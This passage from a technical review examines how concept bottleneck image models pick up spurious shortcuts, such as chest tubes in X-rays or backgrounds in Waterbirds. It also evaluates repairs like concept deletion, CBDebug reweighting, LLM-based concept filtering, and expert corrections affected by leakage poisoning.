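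The other model, which estimates age from brain scans, seemed largely free of known shortcuts. Age explained about 77% of the variance in its output, and a few other concepts together explained less than 1%. A linear probe had ranked employment status and sex highly, but both are correlated with age, and further tests showed no sign that the model depended on them. About 22% of the variance remained unexplained, so the model could still be using something outside the 30 concepts.

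### Support devices in chest X-rays

Chest tubes (the drains in the earlier example) are correlated with collapsed lungs because they are the treatment. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows several X-rays of one patient from the CheXpert collection. The lung is collapsed in three of them, but only one shows a tube. In another, the lung is normal and there is no tube.

The table gives the number of images in Nadir and colleagues' training and validation data, and in their test data. "Device" covers any support device, not only chest tubes.

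| Group | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 416 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 416 |
| Collapsed lung, no device | 690 | 803 |
| Collapsed lung, device | 16,018 | 844 |

In the training and validation data, 96% of the images with a collapsed lung include a device, compared with 1% of those without any finding. A model that detected only devices would classify 97% of these images correctly and 51% of the test images. The link between devices and collapsed lungs is probably weaker in ordinary practice, where doctors also distinguish a collapsed lung from other serious conditions, and patients with those conditions often have devices too.

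A linear classifier trained on the features of BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was right on 63.9% of the test images, but on only 35.6% in the group where it did worst. Giving more weight to the rare groups during training raised these figures to 80.0% and 71.0%. Since the features were the same, most of the original failure must have come from how the classifier used them. Nadir and colleagues' method, which also trains a small network to give similar representations to X-rays of the same patient with the same diagnosis, with and without a device, reached 80.7% and 73.0%.

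Support devices also seem to affect models not trained specifically to detect collapsed lungs. The "wiring" concept mentioned earlier pushed OpenFlamingo towards calling a chest X-ray abnormal. Pacemaker wires and ECG leads appear on X-rays because a doctor already suspected or knew that the patient was ill. But the visual concept ranking study didn't add wires to X-rays or remove them, so the evidence that wires affect the prediction rests on the sensitivity score alone and is weaker than the evidence for ink on skin.

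Researchers can also look for shortcuts without naming them first. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. For all five, networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images that showed only the lungs. Even when the researchers blacked out a whole rectangle containing the lungs in both training and test images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.60, so those facts alone don't explain the result.

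Some of the remaining information may be legitimate, because fluid around the lungs can extend beyond their outline. The result also doesn't show what the cue is. Results for eye photographs were more reassuring. In detecting glaucoma, networks performed best on images showing only the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, and close to chance on images without it.

### One finding as a shortcut for another

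Concept bottlenecks for chest X-rays usually predict a list of findings, such as "pleural effusion" and "enlarged heart". Many ordinary X-ray models output the same kind of list, so testing those outputs is about as close as one can get to testing a bottleneck's concept predictor without using a bottleneck.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray while preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers then added single findings to normal X-rays and recorded how existing models' predictions changed. In every model they tested, adding one finding also affected the predictions for others. For example, adding oedema changed the predictions for hernia.

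The effect was especially strong in ElixrB, one of the large pretrained models, whose predictions for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the researchers added something else. Ark+, another large pretrained model, was affected least, but a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these changes may be correct, because the altered images may actually show an enlarged heart. The radiologists saw one in 35% to 50% of the images to which the generator had added a different finding, and in 92% of those with added oedema. Hernia is a clearer example because it has no such connection with oedema.

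If a bottleneck's concept predictors behave this way, a patient with a lung mass could receive high values for several findings that aren't there. These findings would seem to the doctor to support a diagnosis independently, although the mass caused all of the high values. Cooke and colleagues reduced the problem by adding edited images to the training data, which also improved accuracy for five of the six findings on X-rays from another source. But because each edit added only one finding, the retrained model tended to miss a finding when another was present.

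### Traffic lights and backgrounds

The evidence from driving is much more limited. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang report that background features dominated the concepts learned from dash-camera images, while the model ignored red lights. They attribute this result to *C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022), which makes a more modest claim.

Sawada and Nakamura used BDD-OIA, a set of dash-camera images labelled with the actions open to the driver: go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The dataset also has labels for 21 concepts, such as "green light", added by humans, but their models learned 21 concepts without these labels. They published saliency maps for an earlier model, M-SENN, and described its concepts as hard to interpret. They did not measure how much the model relied on the background, or test whether changing the background or the traffic light changed its decisions.

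The newer model, C-SENN, learns partly from copies of the images in which white noise replaces everything except detected objects. Its concepts should therefore depend more on objects and less on the road and sky. In the published example, one concept responded to a traffic signal. The average F1 score for driving actions rose from 0.539 to 0.618, slightly above the 0.610 of a bottleneck trained with the human labels.

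Better driving predictions don't show that the concepts have the right meaning. C-SENN's concepts had little correlation with the human-labelled ones, and some concentrated on the right-hand side or the bottom of each object. Sawada and Nakamura consider these concepts useful for deciding when to turn or stop, but they could equally be shortcuts. Changing a traffic light from red to green in an otherwise identical image would be a simple test of whether the model uses the light.

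### How much of this carries over to concept bottlenecks

Apart from the S²COPE experiment, the medical audits here concern ordinary classifiers or multimodal models. The audits show that the cues are present in real data and that neural networks learn them. Concept predictors are the same kinds of networks and often train on the same images, so contaminated concepts are likely. The audits don't establish how strong this contamination is, because a cue closely linked with the diagnosis may be less closely linked with each concept.

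Suppose, for example, that 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones have an irregular border, and that patches are related to borders only through the diagnosis. In Nauta and colleagues' data, 20% of the lesions with patches would then have an irregular border, compared with 32% of those without. A network could gain a little by using the patch to predict the concept, but much less than by using it to predict the diagnosis, because every lesion with a patch in these data is benign. Measuring the actual effect would require adding patches to a trained bottleneck model's test images and recording how the value of "irregular border" changes. The same experiment would work for chest tubes and "visible lung edge".

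There is even less evidence about systems in clinical use. Sinha and Zhang describe concept-based models as highly successful in medical diagnosis and financial risk prediction, but the weaknesses they catalogue come from research experiments. They name no case in which a concept bottleneck failed in a clinic, and cite no test for shortcuts in financial data. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because a survey of research papers would not cover failures that a hospital recorded only in its own incident reports. A contaminated concept could also go unnoticed in a clinic as long as most patients fit the pattern in the training data.

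## Removing suspect concepts and retraining

The simplest repair for a model that relies on a spurious concept such as "chest drain" is to delete the concept. Deletion also helps locate the shortcut. If the model becomes robust once all its spurious concepts are gone, the remaining concepts must be free of the shortcut. If it stays fragile, either the label predictor hasn't learned to use the remaining concepts well, or those concepts also carry the shortcut.

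### Deleting a concept without retraining

Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented deleting concepts as a main advantage of post-hoc bottlenecks. They tested it on ten tasks from MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In one task, every training photograph of a table also had a dog, while the test photographs of tables had none. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights for "table" to compensate. The accompanying table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks.

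| Model | Unedited | Concept deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Same, with a side channel | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Deletion alone added only 3 points to the plain bottleneck's accuracy, and rescaling added another 6. The model with a side channel gained less, probably because the channel could still carry information about the dog.

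These edits require knowing which concept is spurious. To test whether people could identify it, the researchers showed 30 volunteers from machine learning the ten most heavily weighted concepts for a class and asked which to delete. The volunteers took about half a minute per task and deleted between three and four concepts on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. So people can often recognise a spurious concept by its name.

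The benefits of deleting concepts have been hard to reproduce. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso et al., 2024) confirmed two of the three main claims about these models, but not the claim that users can edit a whole model this way.

In the case described earlier, in which deleting "cat" left a linear model unable to recognise beds, its accuracy on beds had been 78% before the deletion. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* compares this model with one that has a more flexible label predictor. A linear predictor multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight. The Hoeffding model uses a curve for each concept instead, so its score for a class is

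constant + Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ),

where each curve fⱼ can rise steeply over some concept values and stay flat over others. Deleting "cat" lowered this model's accuracy on beds only from 87% to 82%. Over six such tasks, the linear model's average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, and the Hoeffding model's from 84.8% to 83.1%.

The linear model's collapse is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The test beds had no cats on them, yet the model recognised most of them until the experimenters deleted "cat". One explanation is that a concept's score is rarely zero, even when the concept is absent. If the average score for "cat" is 0.5 and its weight is 8, deleting it lowers every photograph's "bed" score by about 4 points, with or without a cat. That drop alone may make the model choose another class. This would also explain why rescaling helped Yuksekgonul and colleagues more than deletion did.

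### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Later experiments retrain the model after removing the suspect concepts. Most use datasets in which a few training images don't follow the spurious correlation. One is Waterbirds, which is built from the same image sources as TravelingBirds but has only two classes. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds.

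CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex, the reverse of the celebrity task described earlier. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each group.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
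| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

A model that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly and 50% of the test images. In CelebA, the shortcut is gender, and it works mainly for men. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so a model can do well by rarely classifying a man as blond.

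The next experiments use one of several versions of MetaShift. It has 2,738 training photographs of cats and dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

### Two kinds of model and six users

Enouen and Galhotra tested deletion and retraining on two kinds of annotation-free bottleneck. The first, a post-hoc bottleneck, uses CLIP to score concepts written as text. They deliberately included background concepts such as "beach" and "bamboo" in its list, along with descriptions of birds. The second, PIP-Net, finds concepts in the training images. Each concept is an unnamed, recurring kind of image patch, so users judge it from examples.

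Six computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious in both models, for Waterbirds and for MetaShift. The researchers then deleted those concepts and retrained the models in several ways, including their own method, CBDebug. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
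| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Deleting suspect concepts helped PIP-Net slightly and made the post-hoc bottleneck worse. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the same information as the deleted ones, so the model can still use the shortcut. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it can't do the task without them. They suspect the second problem affected the post-hoc bottleneck more, because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200.

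Ordinary retraining fits the label predictor's new weights to the same biased images. In the post-hoc bottleneck for Waterbirds, the most important concepts originally included "beach", "sea", "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" replaced them. In the MetaShift model, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as evidence for a cat.

This replacement can happen without any contaminated concepts. The students saw only the concepts that the model was using, so they could not reject "water" or "bamboo" while those concepts had no weight. The retrained model could then use them because they were still on the full list. Deleting every background concept on the list would have better tested whether the bird concepts were uncontaminated.

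The students also disagreed about which concepts were spurious. Pairs of students who judged the same post-hoc bottleneck agreed on only 51% of its concepts for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift. For PIP-Net, agreement was 98% and 82%.

### How CBDebug retrains a model

CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to work out which training images follow the shortcut. It has three steps before the final retraining:

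1. **Label.** The original concept predictor scores every training image for each concept that the user rejected. These scores, v, stand in for human labels of the shortcut. For example, a high score for "beach" suggests that the bird is in front of water.
2. **Reweight.** Images that break the correlation get more weight, and images that follow it get less.
3. **Augment.** Images with low weights are likely to be mixed with pictures of a rejected concept. A waterbird on water might get some bamboo, for example, while its label stays the same.

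The weights come from a method called permutation weighting. It makes a copy of the data in which the labels y are randomly shuffled, so that they no longer have any link with v. A classifier then learns to distinguish the shuffled pairs (y, v) from the real ones. If η(y, v) is its estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the weight of an image is

u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v)).

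With a perfect classifier and equal amounts of real and shuffled data, this weight equals P(y)P(v) / P(y, v), which is how frequent the combination of y and v would be without the correlation, divided by its actual frequency. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, suppose v is the scanner and y is whether the knee has a spur. Each of the 450 mobile images with a spur gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and each of the 50 fixed images with a spur gets 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 250. The two scanners also have equal total weight among knees without a spur, so the scanner no longer helps to predict the label.

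In practice, both the concept scores and the weights are imperfect. The table compares the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's feedback on Waterbirds with the weights, calculated from the group sizes, that would completely remove the correlation.

| Group | CBDebug weight | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 7.1 | 14.7 |
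| Waterbird on water | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Reweighting reduces the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds but doesn't remove it. In the original training data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of those on land. After reweighting, the figures are about 54% and 9%. Without the correlation, both would be 23%.

CBDebug decides how often to augment an image by subtracting the image's weight from the largest weight, rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1, and raising it to a power γ, usually 2. For the post-hoc bottleneck, the new image blends 75% of the original with 25% of a picture of a rejected concept. For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes in patches that represent rejected concepts.

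In the final step, Enouen and Galhotra retrained all of PIP-Net, including its concept predictor, but only the linear label predictor f of the post-hoc bottleneck. The rise in the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 51.9% therefore came entirely from changes in f. Its concept predictor g did not change, so any contamination in g remained.

The retrained post-hoc bottleneck still misclassified about half of the images in its worst group. Reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6% accuracy, but both results had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across the six sessions, so the difference means little. Combining the two steps helped more clearly for PIP-Net on Waterbirds, reaching 79.4%, compared with 74.2% for reweighting alone and 75.5% for augmentation alone. CBDebug also beat two methods that look for hard training images without human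 feedback, Just Train Twice (71.7%) and Learning from Failure (75.4%).

### Automated feedback and skin lesions

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with the language model GPT-3.5, which judged each text concept by its name. This let them add CelebA and skin images from ISIC. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy in percent. The ISIC column instead shows the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance, because the seven artefacts in that test could combine into 128 groups.

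| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Concepts deleted | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| Augmentation only | 32.9 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 18.6 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

The largest gain was on CelebA, at 42.6 points, but average accuracy there fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A hospital might accept a similar drop for such a gain, but it would need to know about the drop.

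The ISIC result is much weaker evidence than the gain of almost 19 points suggests. The original model did worse than chance, so it had a lot of room to improve. CBDebug's score had a standard deviation of 11.6 points over only three runs, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. Augmentation alone made the model far worse, and Enouen and Galhotra used less of it here (γ = 5) because blending computer-generated pictures into medical images can create a new distribution shift.

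The list of concepts may also have caused difficulty. The artefacts in the test included rulers, ink and coloured patches, but the list consisted of eight clinical signs and general texture words such as "dotted" and "stained". It had no "ruler" concept to reject, and the model may still detect the ruler through a texture concept.

Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that results for the post-hoc bottleneck vary widely between runs and that poor feedback can undo the gains. Their method also treats a concept as spurious for the whole task, so it can't handle a concept that is legitimate evidence for one class but a shortcut for another.

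Retraining a large model can take a lot of computation. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids retraining by estimating what the parameters would have been if the model had been trained without the deleted concepts. The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of a small change in the training problem. But the method still approximates a model trained on the same biased data, so even a perfect approximation would reproduce the weakness of ordinary retraining, in which "bamboo" replaced "forest".

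### Keeping only the bird concepts

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* comes closer to the test missing above. Its experiments used Enouen and Galhotra's list of 533 concepts for Waterbirds to train models that rely on about ten of them. Four of the concepts selected for the Hoeffding model describe birds: "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body". The others were backgrounds such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree", and textures such as "lacelike".

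According to a theorem in the paper, in the ideal case the Hoeffding model doesn't use a concept that adds no information about the class. The model can still use "lake", because in the training data a lake adds information whenever the bird itself is hard to classify.

The experimenters then deleted the background and texture concepts, or retrained the models with only the bird concepts. For comparison, they retrained the models with only the background and texture concepts. The table shows accuracy in percent for each group.

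| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original | 99.7 | 61.2 | 22.1 | 88.3 |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 99.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 77.3 |
| Hoeffding, original | 99.6 | 58.0 | 34.9 | 89.3 |
| Hoeffding, background concepts deleted | 100.0 | 97.7 | 11.7 | 36.1 |
| Hoeffding, retrained on bird concepts | 98.9 | 68.1 | 41.3 | 82.7 |
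| Hoeffding, retrained on background concepts | 99.1 | 47.6 | 23.2 | 90.0 |

Deletion alone greatly increased accuracy on landbirds on water, but only because the model then classified nearly everything as a landbird. Retraining on the bird concepts improved accuracy on both groups that break the training pattern, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The paper's conclusion that these concepts are sufficient for robust classification under distribution shift is too strong, because the retrained Hoeffding model still misclassified 59% of the waterbirds on land, and the linear model 65%.

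With only bird concepts, the Hoeffding model's predictions still depended on the background. It called 41% of the waterbirds on land "waterbird", compared with 83% of those on water. It also called 1% of the landbirds on land "waterbird", compared with 32% of those on water. Both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds in the test set, so the birds' real features can't explain these differences. The background must have changed the scores of concepts named after beaks and bodies.

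The scores for background and texture concepts must also respond partly to the bird, because when the model had only those concepts, it called 23% of the waterbirds on land "waterbird", but only 1% of the landbirds on land. CLIP scores the picture as a whole, so a duck in a forest may well raise the score for "lake".

The bird concepts' names may have made the contamination worse. "Seabird" and "tree-clinging" refer to habitats as well as anatomy, so a picture of the sea or trees partly fits the name even if it contains no bird.

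### Filtering concepts before training

Developers can also remove spurious concepts before the model uses them, much as KnoBo chooses its concepts from medical documents. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) automated this filtering in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*. GPT-3 first proposes concepts for each class. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then writes a one-sentence description of every training image, and GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions. If a keyword correlates strongly with a class, the method removes any proposed concept with a similar meaning.

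On Waterbirds, the keywords with the highest correlations included "tree" (0.58 with landbirds), "perched" (0.50) and "water" (0.46 with waterbirds). The filter reduced the list from 444 concepts to 428. It removed backgrounds such as "a palm tree" and "a beach or ocean scene", but also properties of the bird, such as "a perching posture" and "a green body color". The filter can't separate the two because both are correlated with the label.

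The filter also missed some spurious concepts. For a task with can openers and letter openers, it removed "a can" but kept "envelopes", "a mailbox" and "a kitchen". For cats and dogs, it kept "a litter box" and "a dog tag".

After filtering, LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining concept for every training image, and an ordinary concept bottleneck model learns from the answers. For Waterbirds, this took 295 hours on two graphics cards. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The MetaShift task is again to tell cats from dogs, but here the training photographs show cats on beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test photographs include a shelf.

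| Model | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 72.6 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 31.6 | 71.4 | 45.0 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 55.0 | 64.1 | 82.5 |
| Kim and colleagues' bottleneck | 83.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 |
| Bottleneck with human annotations | 85.0 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 66.0 | 76.0 |

Group DRO trains a model by focusing on the group with the highest error, which requires a group label for every training image. Kim and colleagues didn't need those labels for training, but they used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training each model. Measuring that accuracy requires knowing the shortcut, so "minimal human effort" slightly understates the effort involved.

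The filter seems to account for only a small part of the gain. When Kim and colleagues raised the correlation threshold on MetaShift so far that the filter removed nothing, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.2%, which is still higher than for either CLIP-based bottleneck. On Waterbirds, the filter can't explain any of the difference, because the post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks used lists of bird features without any backgrounds.

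### Contaminated concepts that survive the repair

Kim and colleagues tested whether bird concepts contain information about the background. They took the concept values from two bottlenecks that used Koh and colleagues' 112 bird attributes, and trained a classifier to predict from those values whether the bird was on land or water. The classifier was right 72.8% of the time with values from the post-hoc bottleneck, 53.0% with values from a bottleneck trained on human annotations, and 90.1% with a standard network's features. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

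That information can't come from the real species. If birds and backgrounds had still been linked in the evaluation images, the human-annotated concepts would also have predicted the background well.

No concept on this list has a suspicious name, so a reviewer would find nothing to delete. Yet the post-hoc bottleneck classified only 31.6% of its worst group correctly, compared with 85.0% for the bottleneck with human annotations. When Kim and colleagues used LLaVA to annotate the same 112 attributes, worst-group accuracy was 80.8%. Only about one in five of LLaVA's "yes" answers matched the human labels, but errors do less harm to robustness when they are unrelated to the background.

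The models in this comparison differ in more than their concept values. The post-hoc bottleneck uses exact scores, which can leak information, and a linear label predictor instead of a small network, so contamination may not explain the entire gap. The result for human annotations is encouraging because that bottleneck's concept values contained almost no information about the background, even though it learned its concepts from images in which birds and backgrounds were strongly linked. The Waterbirds dataset has only two kinds of background, and many attributes, such as black wings, occur in both waterbirds and landbirds, so the background predicted most concepts poorly.

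LLaVA's annotations can also reflect spurious correlations. It often labeled openers as wooden when they were lying on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues used other models to isolate the object from its background, then had LLaVA annotate it again, and the share of can openers labeled wooden fell from 21% to 3%. With two concepts corrected this way, worst-group accuracy on the openers rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. This correction changes what the concept predictor learns, whereas deleting a concept leaves the rest of the predictor unchanged.

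Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of ordinary image classifiers, gives another reason to be cautious about repairs that change only the last layer. Wang and Lu ran each network on two versions of an image, one with a visual cue and one without. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappeared. The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the network. They didn't test bottlenecks, but a bottleneck's concept values also come from late layers, so the background may already have influenced the values for beaks and wings.

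In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, suppose a model has the concepts "bone spur" and "mobile scanner", but its "bone spur" detector responds only to the scanner. Deleting "mobile scanner" changes nothing, because "bone spur" carries the same information. If CBDebug then reweights the images so that scanner and spur are no longer linked, and retrains only the label predictor, "bone spur" becomes useless and the model can only guess. Retraining the concept predictor on the reweighted images could teach it to detect real spurs. But CBDebug can calculate those weights only if "mobile scanner" is on the concept list and someone rejects it.

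## Correcting concept values and changing the links between concepts

Deleting a concept changes the model for every patient, whereas an intervention changes one concept value for one patient and needs a person who can see that the value is wrong. A doctor who checks the concepts can therefore make up for some contamination, but how much depends on which part of the model is faulty.

### What a correction repairs

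Suppose a model grades knees from two concepts, "bone spur" and "mobile scanner". In its training data, every knee with a spur was X-rayed on the mobile scanner and every healthy knee on the fixed one. The spur detector responds only to the scanner, and the label predictor adds one grade for each concept present. Neither fault is visible in training, where knees with spurs get grade 2 and healthy knees get grade 0.

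At another hospital, a patient with a spur has an X-ray on the fixed scanner. The model predicts that both concepts are absent and gives grade 0. The doctor sees the spur and changes "bone spur" from 0 to 1, but the grade rises only to 1. To reach the correct grade, the doctor would also have to change "mobile scanner" to 1, which would be false. If the label predictor had relied on the spur alone, correcting "bone spur" would have fixed the grade.

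Correcting a concept value doesn't change the detector, so the next patient with a spur on the fixed scanner gets the same wrong reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with the link reversed, the doctor would have to correct 900 spur values. To find them, the doctor would have to check every image for a spur, which is the detector's job. Some designs store corrections for later use, including one by Steinmann and colleagues that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues cite, but stored corrections can only help with errors like those somebody has already noticed.

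### Leakage poisoning

Corrections can also fail when the label predictor receives information that bypasses the concepts. Suppose a model diagnoses arthritis when 2 × (bone spur) + z is above 1, where z comes from a side channel. On images like those in the training set, z stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the model diagnoses arthritis exactly when "bone spur" is 1. On a noisy image from another machine, z might be −3. Correcting "bone spur" from 0 to 1 then raises the score from −3 to −1, and the model still misses the arthritis.

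In their 2025 work on such models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They compared a concept embedding model's internal concept representations for ordinary bird photographs and for noisy ones. The two sets formed separate clusters and stayed separate even after the researchers corrected every concept. A strict bottleneck doesn't have this problem, because nothing from the image reaches the label predictor once every concept value is replaced.

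The table shows the accuracy of bird species predictions, in percent, before and after the experimenters replaced all 112 concept values with the annotated ones. In the noisy images, they had changed up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum.

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Noisy, before | Noisy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 71.0 | 98.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 |
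| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0 | 83.5 | 3.8 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a side channel | 71.8 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

The side channel helped slightly on ordinary images but lowered performance by more than 30 points on noisy ones. This comparison is good evidence for leakage poisoning because the two post-hoc models differ mainly in the channel.

The strict bottleneck's 98% is less impressive because the species determines all the concept values in the bird data, so an expert who supplies all 112 has practically named the species. Correcting a random 20% of the concept groups gave the strict bottleneck an accuracy of only 38.3% on the noisy images, compared with 80.4% on the ordinary ones.

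Closing the side channel can reduce accuracy, because concept lists are usually incomplete. When the experimenters kept only a quarter of the bird concepts, the strict bottleneck's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 56.5%, while a concept embedding model still reached 74.4%. They therefore propose, as a minimum standard, that after an expert corrects some concepts, any model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those concept values and ignores the image.

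As described earlier, MixCEM, their own model, shrinks the image-dependent part of each concept's vector when the concept prediction is uncertain. As further safeguards, training adds a loss that makes the label predictable from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone, and randomly drops the image-dependent parts so that the model learns to work without them. On ordinary images from the reduced bird set, MixCEM matched the concept embedding model at 74.5%.

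MixCEM's advantage appeared after concepts were corrected on shifted images, which were noisy, blurred, lower in resolution, rotated, or rescaled. With images shrunk to a quarter of their size and all concepts corrected, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding models. In another test, models were trained to judge sums of handwritten digits and then tested on photographs of house numbers. After corrections, MixCEM's area under the ROC curve was about 31 points higher than that of the concept embedding model, but only about 3 points higher than that of a probabilistic bottleneck.

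Most of these shifts make images harder to read without reversing any correlation. The exception is TravelingBirds, where each species' background changes. With the full set of concepts and no corrections, plain bottlenecks did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. Once the experimenters made corrections, only MixCEM and IntCEM stayed above the minimum standard throughout. The experiments also assume that the expert can still see the concepts in the images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if a shift hides a concept from the expert too, nobody can correct it, and some of the poisoning may remain.

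### Whether some leakage is useful

A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and few people will accept a much less accurate model to get a purer explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. C denotes the true concepts, Ĉ their representations in the model, C̄ᵢ the part of concept i's representation that an intervention changes, and R everything else that the label predictor receives.

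- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The rest of the representation carries all the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. What a concept adds about the label sits in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, training adds a label loss computed with every concept set to its true value. A model trained this way, with 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 extra values, was 73.3% accurate before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did, and its accuracy improved when the experimenters corrected them. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted concepts were also among the independent bottleneck's top five.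 Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

This is a strong case for leakage as long as the model stays in its original setting. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, and Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcut learning aside as a general weakness of neural networks. But a side channel that meets the sufficiency condition can still carry shortcuts. If patients imaged on the mobile scanner have worse arthritis for reasons that no listed concept records, the scanner is part of what the image reveals about the label, so the side channel has to carry that information. Leakage that is "benign" in this sense can therefore include shortcuts, because the term describes how a model responds to corrections.

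### Harmful partial corrections

Doctors rarely have time to check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make a prediction worse. For example, suppose a severity score adds one point for a spur and one for a narrowed joint. A patient has a spur and no narrowing, but the model predicts narrowing and no spur. The two errors cancel, so the score is 1, which is correct. If the doctor corrects only the spur, the score becomes 2. Correcting the narrowing as well brings it back to 1.

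Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied such cases in models with a side channel. Let R(S) be the average label loss after someone corrects the set of concepts S. The harm of those corrections is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse on average.

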